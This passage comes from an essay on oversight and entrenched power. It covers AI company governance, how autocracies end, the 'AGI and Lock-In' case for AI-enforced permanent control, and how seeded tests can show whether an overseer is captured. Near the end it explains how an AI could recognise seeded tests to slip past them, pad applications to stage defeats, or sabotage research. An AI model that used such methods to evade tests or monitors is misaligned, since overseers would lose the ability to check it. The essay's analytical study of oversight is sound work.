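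Meta also pays for the board, through a trust that it has topped up several times. The board's reversals matter to the people whose posts they restore. But Meta loses very little by accepting them, so they provide almost no evidence of whether it would accept a ruling that threatened its business.

| Overseer | Who chooses its members | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2023 | The directors | Dismissing the chief executive |
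| OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation's directors | Electing and removing the company's directors, and stopping releases |
| Anthropic's trust | The trustees | Electing and removing a majority of directors |
| Meta's Oversight Board | The board, with trustees whom Meta appointed | Reversing decisions about individual posts |

Neither users nor the wider public elected any member of these bodies. Overseers who choose their own successors are harder for a company to replace with its allies, but they also answer to nobody if they gradually adopt the company's point of view.

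### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when the company was worth about $4 billion. The policy committed Anthropic to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a blog post about what could make Anthropic stop, compares the policy to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens safely.

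Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026 and promised instead to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped while its competitors raced ahead. His argument is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic also had competitors and made the commitment anyway. Nobody at Anthropic had the job of holding the company to that commitment, because its own board could amend the policy after consulting the trust.

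Critics brought up the change again on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. Anthropic has long answered such criticism by arguing that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front.

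Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He added that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

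The delay is some evidence that the company's structure works. Anthropic's leaders had new shareholders to please and still put off a valuable product, as they had told investors they might. But the delay is not evidence that anyone could have forced them to do it. Amodei presented it as Anthropic's own choice, and Anthropic can also choose to end it. He seems to see the problem, since he wants a law that would require such delays.

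### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said that an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

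The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with the group. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Later that month, METR published the results of its tests of OpenAI's internal monitoring, including the weaknesses it found and the changes it recommended.

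Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers disclosed. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting confidential information, and a company that can't trust its staff to protect it when they talk to evaluators may stop letting evaluators in. But evaluators depend on insiders to tell them where to look. Employees who have watched three colleagues lose their jobs may say less to the next evaluator, even if all three dismissals were justified.

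Like the water inspector whose minister could dismiss her, a safety researcher who reports a problem to an outsider can be fired, and may lose company shares as well as a salary. The Foundation's safety committee could reduce that risk if staff could bring such disputes to it and it had the power to protect them. It would be more credible if fewer of the Foundation's other directors also sat on the company's board.

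### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) disagreed over whether a company may restrict what a government does with AI. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

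When Anthropic refused to drop its usage restrictions in February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures as likely retaliation for the company's public stance. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend one of the sanctions while the case went on.

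The department said it had no plans for either of the uses Anthropic objected to, and that a private supplier should not decide what an elected government may lawfully do. Anthropic replied that current models were too unreliable to control weapons on their own, and that the law did not yet account for how much AI can work out about people from data anyone can buy.

An AI supplier that refuses a government's order can restrain that government, as officials who refuse orders can, and this restraint becomes more important as software replaces those officials. But voters did not choose Anthropic, and even a majority of its shareholders can't vote out its founders. If a company can refuse to help with surveillance, it could also refuse to help with something voters want.

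Its refusal also had a limited effect, because the department could buy from another company. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified networks within hours of the breakdown. OpenAI says its contract also rules out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but critics doubt that the wording adds much to existing law. A government with several suppliers needs only one to agree, so one company's refusal is a much weaker check than the refusal of a whole office of officials.

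The sanctions might make the next supplier more cautious about refusing. Hegseth could have only ended the contract, and few people would have disputed his right to do so. Supply-chain laws exist to keep out suppliers that might sabotage the government or spy on it. Using them against a company over contract terms also threatens its business with other customers.

### Asking the public

AI companies have also asked ordinary people what they want. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for an AI system. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries on how its models should behave.

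The newsletter Obsolete calls such input little more than dressed-up "market research", because the companies decide whether to use it and never ask whether they should build the technology at all. Obsolete asked Amodei a series of questions about this in November 2026 and had received no answer by publication.

Amodei had been responding to a different charge, reported by Axios, that many people at Anthropic want to hand some decisions to AI. He called this absurd and said that his essays constantly stress the need for "legitimate democratic processes". In a February interview, he suggested that representative bodies might one day have input into Claude's constitution, but said he would not do this now because legislatures are so slow. Anthropic has also invited the public to submit its hardest questions about AI and promised to show its work as it addresses them.

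Anthropic added a principle about disability rights to Claude's constitution because of the 2023 exercise, and OpenAI revised parts of its published guidelines after its survey. But market research changes products too, so these revisions don't settle whether the exercises were a form of oversight. In Bovens's terms, both were consultation. The 1,000 Americans could tell Anthropic what they thought, but they could not have made it explain itself if it had ignored all their principles.

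## What would make concentrated control last

Anthropic's founders can win any shareholder vote, but they could still lose customers to a better competitor. AI could make control easier to gain without making it last much longer. Most of the evidence on how control ends comes from autocracies, because political scientists have recorded how hundreds of them ended.

### How autocracies end

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. They define a regime as the rules, written or unwritten, that determine which group leaders can come from, so one regime can outlive several leaders. Only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. Military regimes had about a 13% chance of ending in any given year, compared with about 2% for monarchies.

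Long-serving leaders are the most useful comparison for entrenchment. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) studied how autocrats with at least twenty years in power, excluding monarchs, left office after the Cold War. Death removed 31% of them, protests 24% and coups 10%. A year later, the same regime was still in place in 45% of cases, a new autocracy had replaced it in 31%, and the country had become a democracy in 24%. Among autocrats who left after less than twenty years, 48% of cases led to democracy. Long-serving leaders weaken the institutions that democracy needs, though some of these countries may have had poor prospects for democracy all along.

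Lawful extensions of power also tend to last. Thirteen authoritarian leaders extended their term limits between 1992 and 2009, and twelve of them stayed in power for at least another decade, died in office, or both. This count excludes failed attempts. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite research by Kristin McKie, who found that about half of the leaders who tried to get around a final term failed.

If AI prevented every coup and every successful protest, and the other risks stayed the same, 66% of exits from office would remain, and long-serving leaders would last about one and a half times as long. To last ten times as long, they would have to prevent nine out of ten exits.

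### Which endings AI could prevent

An AI ruler would not die, but most autocracies already survive a ruler's death. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reports that after 79 dictators died in office between 1946 and 2012, the regime survived the following year in 87% of cases, compared with 43% after other kinds of exit. According to Good Authority, leaders who died in office had ruled for 16 years on average, and other leaders for seven. But the risk adds up over successive deaths. If each had a 13% chance of ending the regime, about half of all regimes would be gone after five.

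Most autocrats avoid naming a successor, because the successor could gather supporters and take over early. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan chose his in 2019 and kept a powerful post for himself, but lost it when his successor turned on him during protests in January 2022. Instructing an AI system to continue a leader's policies would not remove the problem of succession, because whoever controlled the system after the leader's death would in practice be the successor.

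AI could make it harder for people in power to change their own regime. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) catalogues more than 1,900 regimes and finds that they most often ended through coups or changes guided by the people already in power. In Spain, for example, after Francisco Franco died in 1975, the king he had chosen and officials from his government dismantled the dictatorship, and the country held free elections in 1977. They would have found this harder if software throughout the state had been enforcing Franco's rules.

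A leader's allies often split before he falls. In Burkina Faso, allies of President Blaise Compaoré left his party in 2010, soldiers mutinied in 2011, and protests forced him out in 2014. AI could take over the work of people who might defect, but a leader who pushes them aside too soon may lose power. President Abdelaziz Bouteflika of Algeria reduced the army's influence in his inner circle, and Kendall-Taylor and Frantz say this contributed to his loss of control when mass protests began in 2019. A leader who replaced his generals with AI would need the AI to be able to protect him before the generals had a reason to let him fall.

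Poverty and slow growth also make regimes more likely to collapse, so if AI makes countries richer, it should help whoever is in power, including democratic governments. Djuve and colleagues also found that regimes that mixed democratic and autocratic features broke down more often than full democracies or full autocracies. Leaders who dismantle checks through lawful steps usually pass through this unstable mixed stage, and AI might help them most at that stage.

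Foreign powers rarely remove autocrats by force, but they can withhold technology. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* reports that Russia has to import chips through semi-legal schemes at a premium. As of May 2026, only about 7% of its 15 million video cameras were connected to AI. A contractor also failed to complete a system that Russia's security service, the FSB, had commissioned to identify opposition figures and forecast protests. China is much less exposed to this pressure. According to The Insider, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4 model entirely on Huawei chips, and China supplies hardware and algorithms to Russia, Iran and North Korea. Sanctions also have little effect on chips that a government already has in isolated data centres.

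Genuine elections may be the hardest of these threats for AI to remove. *Autocratic Elections* describes how a regime can lose to a coordinated opposition, or face protests and coups triggered by the vote. In 2016 Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled Gambia for 22 years, lost to Adama Barrow, an estate agent who had not originally planned to run. An election gives a ruler's opponents a shared date and a candidate, so they don't have to find each other in secret. Surveillance can make organising harder, but a secret ballot and an honest count can still end a leader's rule, as they did in Hungary in 2026.

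### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best measurement of AI's effect on any of these threats concerns protest. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with local governments' contracts for facial-recognition AI. Police bought more of it in the quarter after local unrest, so simply comparing unrest in places with more and less AI would give a misleading picture of its effect.

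The researchers avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people gather and which the police can't control. They estimated how much unrest each area's weather would tend to produce over three months, then checked whether this effect was weaker where police already had more AI. An increase of one standard deviation in police AI, a large but not extreme difference between areas, cut the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. The same increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together cut it by about half. Cameras alone had no clear effect, and neither did AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools.

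The weather is close to random, but police forces that buy AI may also be improving in other ways. The result still held when the researchers took account of police hiring and past unrest. The basic estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Censorship could also distort the news records, but the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently.

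Chinese police forces that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. This fits the worry that leaders will need fewer people who could refuse an order. But Beraja and colleagues explicitly don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their study shows that AI reduced unrest over a few years, but it can't show that the Communist Party will stay in power longer. Large demonstrations against pandemic controls broke out two years after the data end.

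The study's other main finding matters more for the long run. Firms that won a police contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, a 49% increase, many of them for commercial customers. They also became three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression seems to have supported innovation here, even though autocracies often fall behind because they frighten or rob their innovators.

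*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), a follow-up by the same four economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest. This suggests that demand extends well beyond China, but it is not an independent test of whether the technology reduces protest.

### Dependence without repression

Control of a benefits agency can last for decades without any repression if replacing its AI supplier is too expensive. Suppose an agency pays its supplier $20 million a year, and a competitor offers the same service for $15 million. Moving the records, rebuilding the rules, retraining staff and running both systems during the transition would cost $60 million, which the agency would take twelve years to recover. A minister who expects to serve for four years would save only $20 million in that time,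 so the minister keeps the old supplier, and the next minister does the same for the same reason.

The cost of leaving also gives the supplier influence over policy. It can charge heavily for a change it dislikes or put it at the end of a long queue. The officials who used to decide claims by hand retire, and eventually nobody in the agency can tell whether a new system is applying the rules correctly. Stead and Hobbs add that alternatives may disappear altogether, which could happen if competitors stop bidding for contracts they never win.

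An institution may remain dependent on a computer system even after a national scandal over its faults. The UK Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, which wrongly showed money missing from branches. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in branches. In December 2019 a High Court judge ruled that faults in Horizon could cause such shortfalls. More than five years later, the Post Office was still paying Fujitsu to run Horizon because a replacement wasn't ready.

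AI may be easier to replace than Horizon, which is not an AI system. The US Department of War had a second supplier within hours of its relationship with Anthropic breaking down, since one company's general-purpose model can do much of what another's can. AI that reads and rewrites old software should also make it cheaper to switch suppliers. The records, local rules and habits built around a system are harder to move, especially if the contract gives the supplier ownership of them.

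An agency can depend on a supplier without being controlled by it. The Post Office depended on Fujitsu, but Fujitsu did not decide its policy towards its branches. Dependence becomes entrenchment when the supplier, or the officials who run the system, can block a change that the minister has the legal power to order.

### The argument for control that lasts millions of years

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could keep an institution pursuing the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim that this would be technically feasible, not that it is likely. The goals could be those of a tyrant or of a constitution that protects everyone's rights.

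One argument that control could last starts with the fact that computers can copy information and correct errors in it. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of its goals, and each has an independent 1% chance of an error in a given detail between checks. If the institution restores whatever most copies agree on, it will get that detail wrong only about once in 3,400 checks. With eleven copies, it will do so about once in two billion.

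A written statement of an institution's goals can be unclear about cases its writers never imagined, even if the text is perfectly preserved. The institution could therefore store whole AI systems that understand the goals, and restart an original copy whenever a dispute arose. Other AI systems with the same goals would fill every important post, monitor each other and approve their own replacements. If they began to change, the institution could reset them to an earlier state. The systems would not age, and copies kept far apart would survive a local disaster.

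All this depends on some large assumptions:

- AI can do everything people do, including running factories and armies.
- The people who build it can reliably give it the goals they choose.
- One institution has overwhelming power, or most of the world's major powers agree to create and protect it.

Concentrated control would be more likely to last without the rivalry between states that has ended many regimes. While serious rivals remain, an institution that refuses to change may lose to one that adapts. Rivals could agree to set up a shared institution, but each would have to be confident that the institution's AI was not secretly loyal to another rival.

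The AI system's goals might also drift. If it stored them separately from everything it learned, the institution would only need to protect that part. But people's values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that if AI is similar, new experiences could occasionally change its goals. Resetting the system would undo the drift, but it would also erase what the system had learned, leaving the institution less able to handle anything new. Error correction also wouldn't fix a mistake in the original, since every copy would preserve it.

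Computers also wear out. Stead and Hobbs report that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. An institution that wanted to outlast its suppliers would need its own chip factories, power stations and mines. For now, it would also need engineers willing to keep working for it. AI that could do everything would remove this dependence on people, but developing it may be the hardest part of making control last.

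Permanent control requires an extremely small chance of ending in any given year. If the yearly chance is *p* and never changes, the share of regimes that survive *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*:

| Yearly chance of ending | Time until half have ended |
|---|---|
| 13%, as for military regimes | 5 years |
| 2%, as for monarchies | 34 years |
| 0.07% | About 1,000 years |
| 0.00007% | About 1 million years |

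We can learn about control over years from the Chinese study, and over decades from the records of autocracies. Even if AI only made a military regime as durable as monarchies already are, the regime's yearly risk of ending would fall from 13% to 2%. That could be enough to keep people from contesting their government for most of their adult lives.

No historical record can show that control would be permanent. Geddes and colleagues' data contain 4,587 yearly observations. Even if no regime had ended in that data, it would show only, with 95% confidence, that the yearly risk of a regime ending was below about 0.07%. A yearly risk near that limit would still end half of all regimes within about a thousand years. Arguments that control could last longer depend on reasoning about machines that nobody has built yet.

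## How to tell real accountability from formal compliance

Entrenched rulers usually keep their courts and auditors, so outsiders have to work out whether these bodies could still overrule anyone. The bodies' published records are often not enough to tell, as with the hypothetical benefits tribunal that reversed nothing in six years.

An observation supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio, which here is the chance of seeing the observation if the overseer is captured, divided by the chance of seeing it if the overseer is doing its job. If the ratio is close to 1, the observation is almost no evidence of whether the overseer is captured, even if it looks good in an annual report.

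### The surveillance court's approval rate

Critics have long called the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a rubber stamp. Congress created it in 1978 to decide when the government may secretly wiretap or search people it suspects of spying or terrorism. The court works in secret and usually hears only the government's side. In 2025, the government filed 250 final applications for electronic surveillance, and the court approved all of them and modified eight (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026).

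The department also reports a second count, by the court's own administrators, that makes the court look much stricter. Of 257 proposed applications for surveillance or searches, the court granted 157 unchanged, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. In total, it changed or refused 39% of the applications.

The counts differ because the government must send the court a draft at least a week in advance. If a judge objects, the government can rewrite the draft or drop it, so weak requests rarely become final applications. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts a request as denied if the government drops it after learning that the court would refuse it. Modifications include shortening the surveillance or requiring the government to report back.

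*The Data on FISA Warrants* (Brenner, 2013) uses this screening to defend the court. The chief judge had just revealed that 24.4% of submissions over three months changed substantially after the court's questions, as Lawfare also reported. Brenner, a former inspector general of the National Security Agency, added that ordinary courts had refused only five of 13,593 wiretap applications between 2008 and 2012. Few people think those courts are captured, so a very high approval rate can't be good evidence of capture.

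A defendant can often challenge an ordinary wiretap later, so the judge who approves it is not the last check on it, and the police know this when they apply. Surveillance court orders rarely face such a challenge, which makes the comparison between the two less reassuring than it looks.

The share of requests that the court changes is also hard to interpret. The court changed or refused about 26% of surveillance and search applications in 2024 and 39% in 2025, by the administrators' count. The judges may have become stricter, or the government's drafts may have got worse. The Washington Times (2018) reported 26 full and 50 partial denials in 2017, compared with 21 rejections in roughly the court's first four decades. But the older total probably left out drafts that the government dropped.

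### What an approval is worth

Suppose a real overseer approves 99.5% of the requests that survive screening, and a captured one approves 99.9%. The chance of 100 approvals in a row is then about 61% (0.995^100) for the real overseer and about 90% (0.999^100) for the captured one. A run of 100 approvals is only about 1.5 times as likely with a captured overseer, so it is weak evidence of capture.

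A seeded test, in which someone places a known violation before the overseer, can provide much stronger evidence. Suppose a real overseer catches such a violation 80% of the time and a captured one 5% of the time:

| Observation | Chance if real | Chance if captured | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 approvals in a row | 61% | 90% | Capture, by 1.5 to 1 |
| One refusal | 0.5% | 0.1% | Real oversight, by 5 to 1 |
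| One seeded violation missed | 20% | 95% | Capture, by 4.75 to 1 |
| Three seeded violations missed | 0.8% | 86% | Capture, by about 107 to 1 |
| One seeded violation caught | 80% | 5% | Real oversight, by 16 to 1 |

An outsider would learn as much from three missed violations as from about 1,165 straight approvals. Someone who initially puts the chance of capture at 10% should raise it to 14% after 100 straight approvals, but to 92% after three missed violations.

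These figures assume that the tests are independent. If all three violations used the same disguise, a real overseer that missed one would probably miss the others too. Three misses would then be little stronger evidence than one, and would raise the 10% only to about 35%. Rost's warning that checks can fail together also applies to tests, since several may depend on the same staff or software.

### Overseers who miss what they can't see

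Government investigators have run seeded tests on real overseers. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, submitted 20 fictitious products to Energy Star, the federal programme that certifies energy-efficient appliances. Energy Star certified 15 of them, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. It had relied heavily on manufacturers' claims about their products, and it later required independent certification. In 2015, news organisations reported that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

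By the calculation above, 67 misses out of 70 would be overwhelming evidence of capture, but nobody thinks the screeners were helping smugglers. The calculation leaves out a third explanation, that the overseer is honest but can't see the problem. Such an overseer might also miss 95% of the violations, and then no number of misses would distinguish it from a captured one. A tester could tell them apart by repeating the test with the evidence in plain view. An honest overseer should then catch most of the violations, while a captured one would still find reasons to approve.

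Faulty applications to the surveillance court show how much an honest judge can miss. Since 2001 the FBI has required agents to keep a file of documents supporting every factual statement in an application, and a supervisor has to certify the file. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) examined 29 applications that the court had approved and found breaches of these rules in all of them. The government then told the court about 209 errors in the applications, four of which it considered material. For another 209 statements, the supporting documents were missing from the file but turned up elsewhere.

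The court relies on the government's declaration that its facts are sound, so even a completely independent judge would probably have approved the same applications. The number of drafts a court modifies reflects how it treats the facts it receives, but not whether those facts are true.

Lawfare found the details of the audit of 29 FISA applications much less alarming than its summary, because almost none of the errors could plausibly have misled the court. An earlier review is harder to dismiss. WABE's *Justice Department IG Finds Widespread Problems With FBI's FISA Applications* reports that it found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's application to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. Even if most of the errors in the 29 applications were trivial, supervisors had certified files that did not support the applications, which is a familiar kind of formal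 compliance.

The inspector general found all this because he could choose the applications and read the underlying files. Access to raw records is therefore a good practical test of accountability, but an institution can fail to keep the records. The FBI could not find the original files for four of the 29 applications, and files for at least 183 of more than 7,000 applications were missing, destroyed or incomplete. An auditor should check whether the missing files come disproportionately from sensitive cases. Someone outside the institution also needs access. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) says that outsiders don't regard internal audits as credible, partly because organisations rarely publish the results.

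### Rulings against the institution

An overseer's refusal is better evidence of independence if the institution badly wanted approval. In March 2026 the surveillance court ruled against the government on Section 702, a programme that collects the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. It also picks up messages from Americans in contact with them. Agencies must record any search of the data for a particular American, and since 2024 the FBI has faced stricter rules on approvals and written reasons. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that analysts had been using a filter to reach Americans' messages without these steps, and that the court ordered the government to rebuild the filter.

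The two sides disagree about how bad this was. The Brennan Center for Justice's *FISA Section 702* (2026) calls it a continuing violation by the FBI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) describes a dropdown menu for narrowing a search, and says the government did not originally count using the menu as a separate search but now records and restricts it as one.

The court also allowed the programme to continue for another year, and collection went on under its order after Congress let the law behind the programme lapse in June. The government reportedly appealed the ruling, which it had little reason to do if the ruling did not restrict it. The appeal is therefore some evidence against the possible criticism that the court objected to a menu and approved everything that mattered.

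Counting rulings against a government can be a misleading way to measure judicial independence. José Toharia's *Judicial Independence in an Authoritarian Regime* (1975) found that ordinary judges in Franco's Spain were fairly independent, partly because the regime sent political cases to special courts. Counting the ordinary judges' rulings would have made Spain look freer than it was. Gretchen Helmke's *The Logic of Strategic Defection* (2002) found that Argentine judges ruled against governments more often when those governments were about to lose power. A ruling against a government in that position is little evidence of how the judge would have ruled two years earlier.

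A separate test is how an institution responds after a court rules against it. In 2018, the surveillance court found the FBI's rules for searching Section 702 data inadequate. The FBI appealed, largely lost, and only then agreed to record its searches for Americans and document the reasons, according to Just Security's *How to Address Newly Revealed Abuses of Section 702 Surveillance*. Searches later fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to The Volokh Conspiracy and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The staff of the privacy board, which Trump had left with one member, reported that the FBI followed the newest rules in 98.5% of its searches.

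But these figures cover only the searches that the FBI recorded. As Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues, searches made through the filter could escape both the audits and the annual count. If agents had made 1,000 of them in 2025, for example, the true compliance rate would have been about 87%. Outsiders don't know how many they made. The law required the government to publish the March ruling or a summary by 13 September, but by late October it had published neither.

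### Promises compared with conduct

In *Sham Constitutions* (2013), David Law and Mila Versteeg measured the gap between what governments promise and what they do. They recorded which rights each country's constitution promises, then used separate human rights data to check whether the government respects those rights. Each country is scored only on the rights in its own constitution. They call a constitution a sham if it promises many rights that the government doesn't respect, and weak if it promises few rights and the government respects few in practice.

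The same method would work for a company's charter or an agency's mission statement, if someone other than the institution measured its conduct. Its main drawback is that an institution can improve its score by promising less. Some New York employers similarly avoid the requirements of the city's hiring law by deciding that it doesn't cover them. Human rights data also depend heavily on victims and journalists reporting abuse, and a claimant can't report that software misread her file if she never learns of it.

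Judges' independence also differs between law and practice. In *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence* (2003), Lars Feld and Stefan Voigt built two indexes for 57 countries. The de jure index covers legal protections, such as how long judges' terms are and who appoints them. The de facto index covers what happened in practice, including how long judges actually served, whether governments removed them early, and whether judges' pay and the court's budget kept up with inflation. Economic growth was higher where judges were independent in practice, but had no clear connection with the legal protections.

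Legal protections can still help. James Melton and Tom Ginsburg, in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?* (2014), found that courts were more independent in practice when the constitution had safeguards for both selecting and removing judges.

An overseer's job security is easy to measure but can be misleading, because a government has no reason to dismiss a judge who always agrees with it. A better measure compares what happens to overseers who rule against the institution with what happens to their colleagues. Mark Ramseyer and Eric Rasmusen made this comparison in *Why Are Japanese Judges So Conservative in Politically Charged Cases?* (2001) and found that judges who defied the governing party on sensitive questions tended to get worse postings afterwards. But even this measure fails when judges are too frightened to defy the government at all, because there are then no punishments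 to observe.

It also matters whom the overseer embarrassed. Michael Horowitz, the inspector general behind the reports on FBI surveillance, kept his job when Trump dismissed many of his colleagues in January 2025. His best-known report had criticised the surveillance of a Trump adviser, so we can't infer much about whether he would have kept his job if he had embarrassed Trump.

### Appeals and who can bring them

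In recent years, British tribunals have decided roughly two-thirds of appeals over the main disability benefit in the claimant's favour. This shows that the tribunals can overrule the department, but it may also mean that the department makes many bad decisions. A low reversal rate is just as hard to interpret.

The parties also influence which cases reach a ruling. George Priest and Benjamin Klein showed in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that if both sides can predict the result, they will settle the obvious cases and litigate the close ones. Each side may then win about half of the remaining cases, whether the judges are strict or lenient. An institution can also choose which losses to appeal, as the department behind Robodebt did when it left its tribunal defeats unchallenged. An outsider would learn more by having independent reviewers decide a random sample of cases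 again, including those nobody appealed.

Appeal rates also leave out people who could not appeal. In 2025 the US government had 349,823 targets under Section 702. It notified defendants that it planned to use certain foreign intelligence surveillance in only six criminal proceedings, up from two in 2024. Most of the targets are foreigners who will never face an American court, which partly explains the low figure. But Americans whose messages the programme collects also rarely find out. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they could not show that the government would intercept their communications.

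A right to complain is a poor test of accountability by itself. An investigator could ask how many of the people affected by a decision know about it, how many of those can get the file, and how many reach someone who can change the result. An agency can score well on the last question by treating the few who get that far generously.

### Staged defeats

An institution that knows how outsiders judge it can arrange for its overseer to refuse it occasionally. In the earlier calculation, a refusal is five times as likely under real oversight as under captured oversight, which is enough to offset the evidence from about 400 approvals. A captured overseer could therefore look genuine by refusing one unimportant request in every few hundred.

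A government may lose a major court case and still keep control. Tamir Moustafa's *The Struggle for Constitutional Power* (2007) describes how Egypt's Supreme Constitutional Court struck down the electoral law in 1990, which forced parliament to dissolve. The president's party then won the new election. The court could do this partly because it did not challenge the regime on matters more central to the regime's survival, and it upheld the emergency security courts that the government used against its opponents. The judges were not following orders, and many people benefited from their rulings. When they later caused the government more trouble over elections, President Hosni Mubarak appointed a chief justice from outside the court.

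A ruling against an institution is stronger evidence of real oversight when the institution loses more by it. Suppose a real overseer and a captured one each have a 30% chance of issuing a harmless ruling against the institution in a given year. Such a ruling doesn't help us distinguish between them. But if a ruling that would force the institution to give up something important has a 10% chance under a real overseer and a 1% chance under a captured one, seeing that ruling favours real oversight by 10 to 1.

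Outsiders can't always tell how much a defeat hurts an institution, and the institution can pretend to be hurt. A defeat is harder to stage when an opponent chose the case, or when other people can rely on the ruling in their own cases. A staged defeat is useful only if people hear about it, so the government's failure to publish the March 2026 ruling is some evidence that the surveillance court really did rule against it. But this secrecy also makes it harder for Congress and voters to hold the government to account.

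### AI in staging and detection

AI would make small defeats very easy to produce. An office that wanted its court to look strict could have software add an unnecessary target or an extra month of surveillance to every fifth draft. The judge would remove these additions, the modification rate would reach 20%, and the office would still get everything it needed. There is no evidence that the Justice Department has done this, but someone who looked only at the totals could not rule it out.

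Auditors could detect padding in surveillance applications by checking the documents that came before the drafts. Before lawyers draft an application, an FBI agent fills in a form saying what they want and why. AI could compare thousands of these forms with the drafts, flag any request that appeared only in the draft, and check whether the office ever fought to keep it. A careful office could pad the forms too, but it would need the agents to cooperate unless software also filled in the forms.

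AI could also help a captured overseer recognise seeded tests. If it recognises half of them and catches those, it will catch about 53% of the violations overall instead of 5%. Three misses would then favour capture by only 13 to 1 instead of 107 to 1. If it recognises about 79% of the tests, it will catch as many violations as a real overseer, and the test won't distinguish the two. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models, which are now old, could distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could.

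Testers can use AI as well. Writing a convincing false claim used to take an investigator days, so a tester might have reused one design. Software can write hundreds of different claims, with ordinary spelling mistakes and dull supporting documents, which makes them harder to recognise and the results more independent. But if the tester and the overseer buy their AI from the same supplier, the overseer's system may recognise the tester's writing, or miss the same violations that the tester's system fails to plant.

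The people who sign decisions can be tested too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors pick a piece of work at an AI company and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody there understands it well enough, the work would stop until somebody does. The paper also discusses a proposal by Chan and colleagues to test a company's oversight, in which an AI system is instructed to sabotage research and the company checks whether the sabotage is caught.

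Comprehension audits would suit a benefits agency just as well. An official who had read the file could explain why a claim failed, while one who had only signed the draft probably could not. The answers would be harder to fake than a written justification, which software can produce for any decision. The auditor should pick the cases at the last minute, since officials might prepare if they knew them in advance. An official may also understand a decision but have no power to change it. To check for that, the auditor could pick a decision that the official agrees is wrong, ask the official to reverse it, and see whether the claimant gets paid.

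## Which checks could hold against a powerful institution

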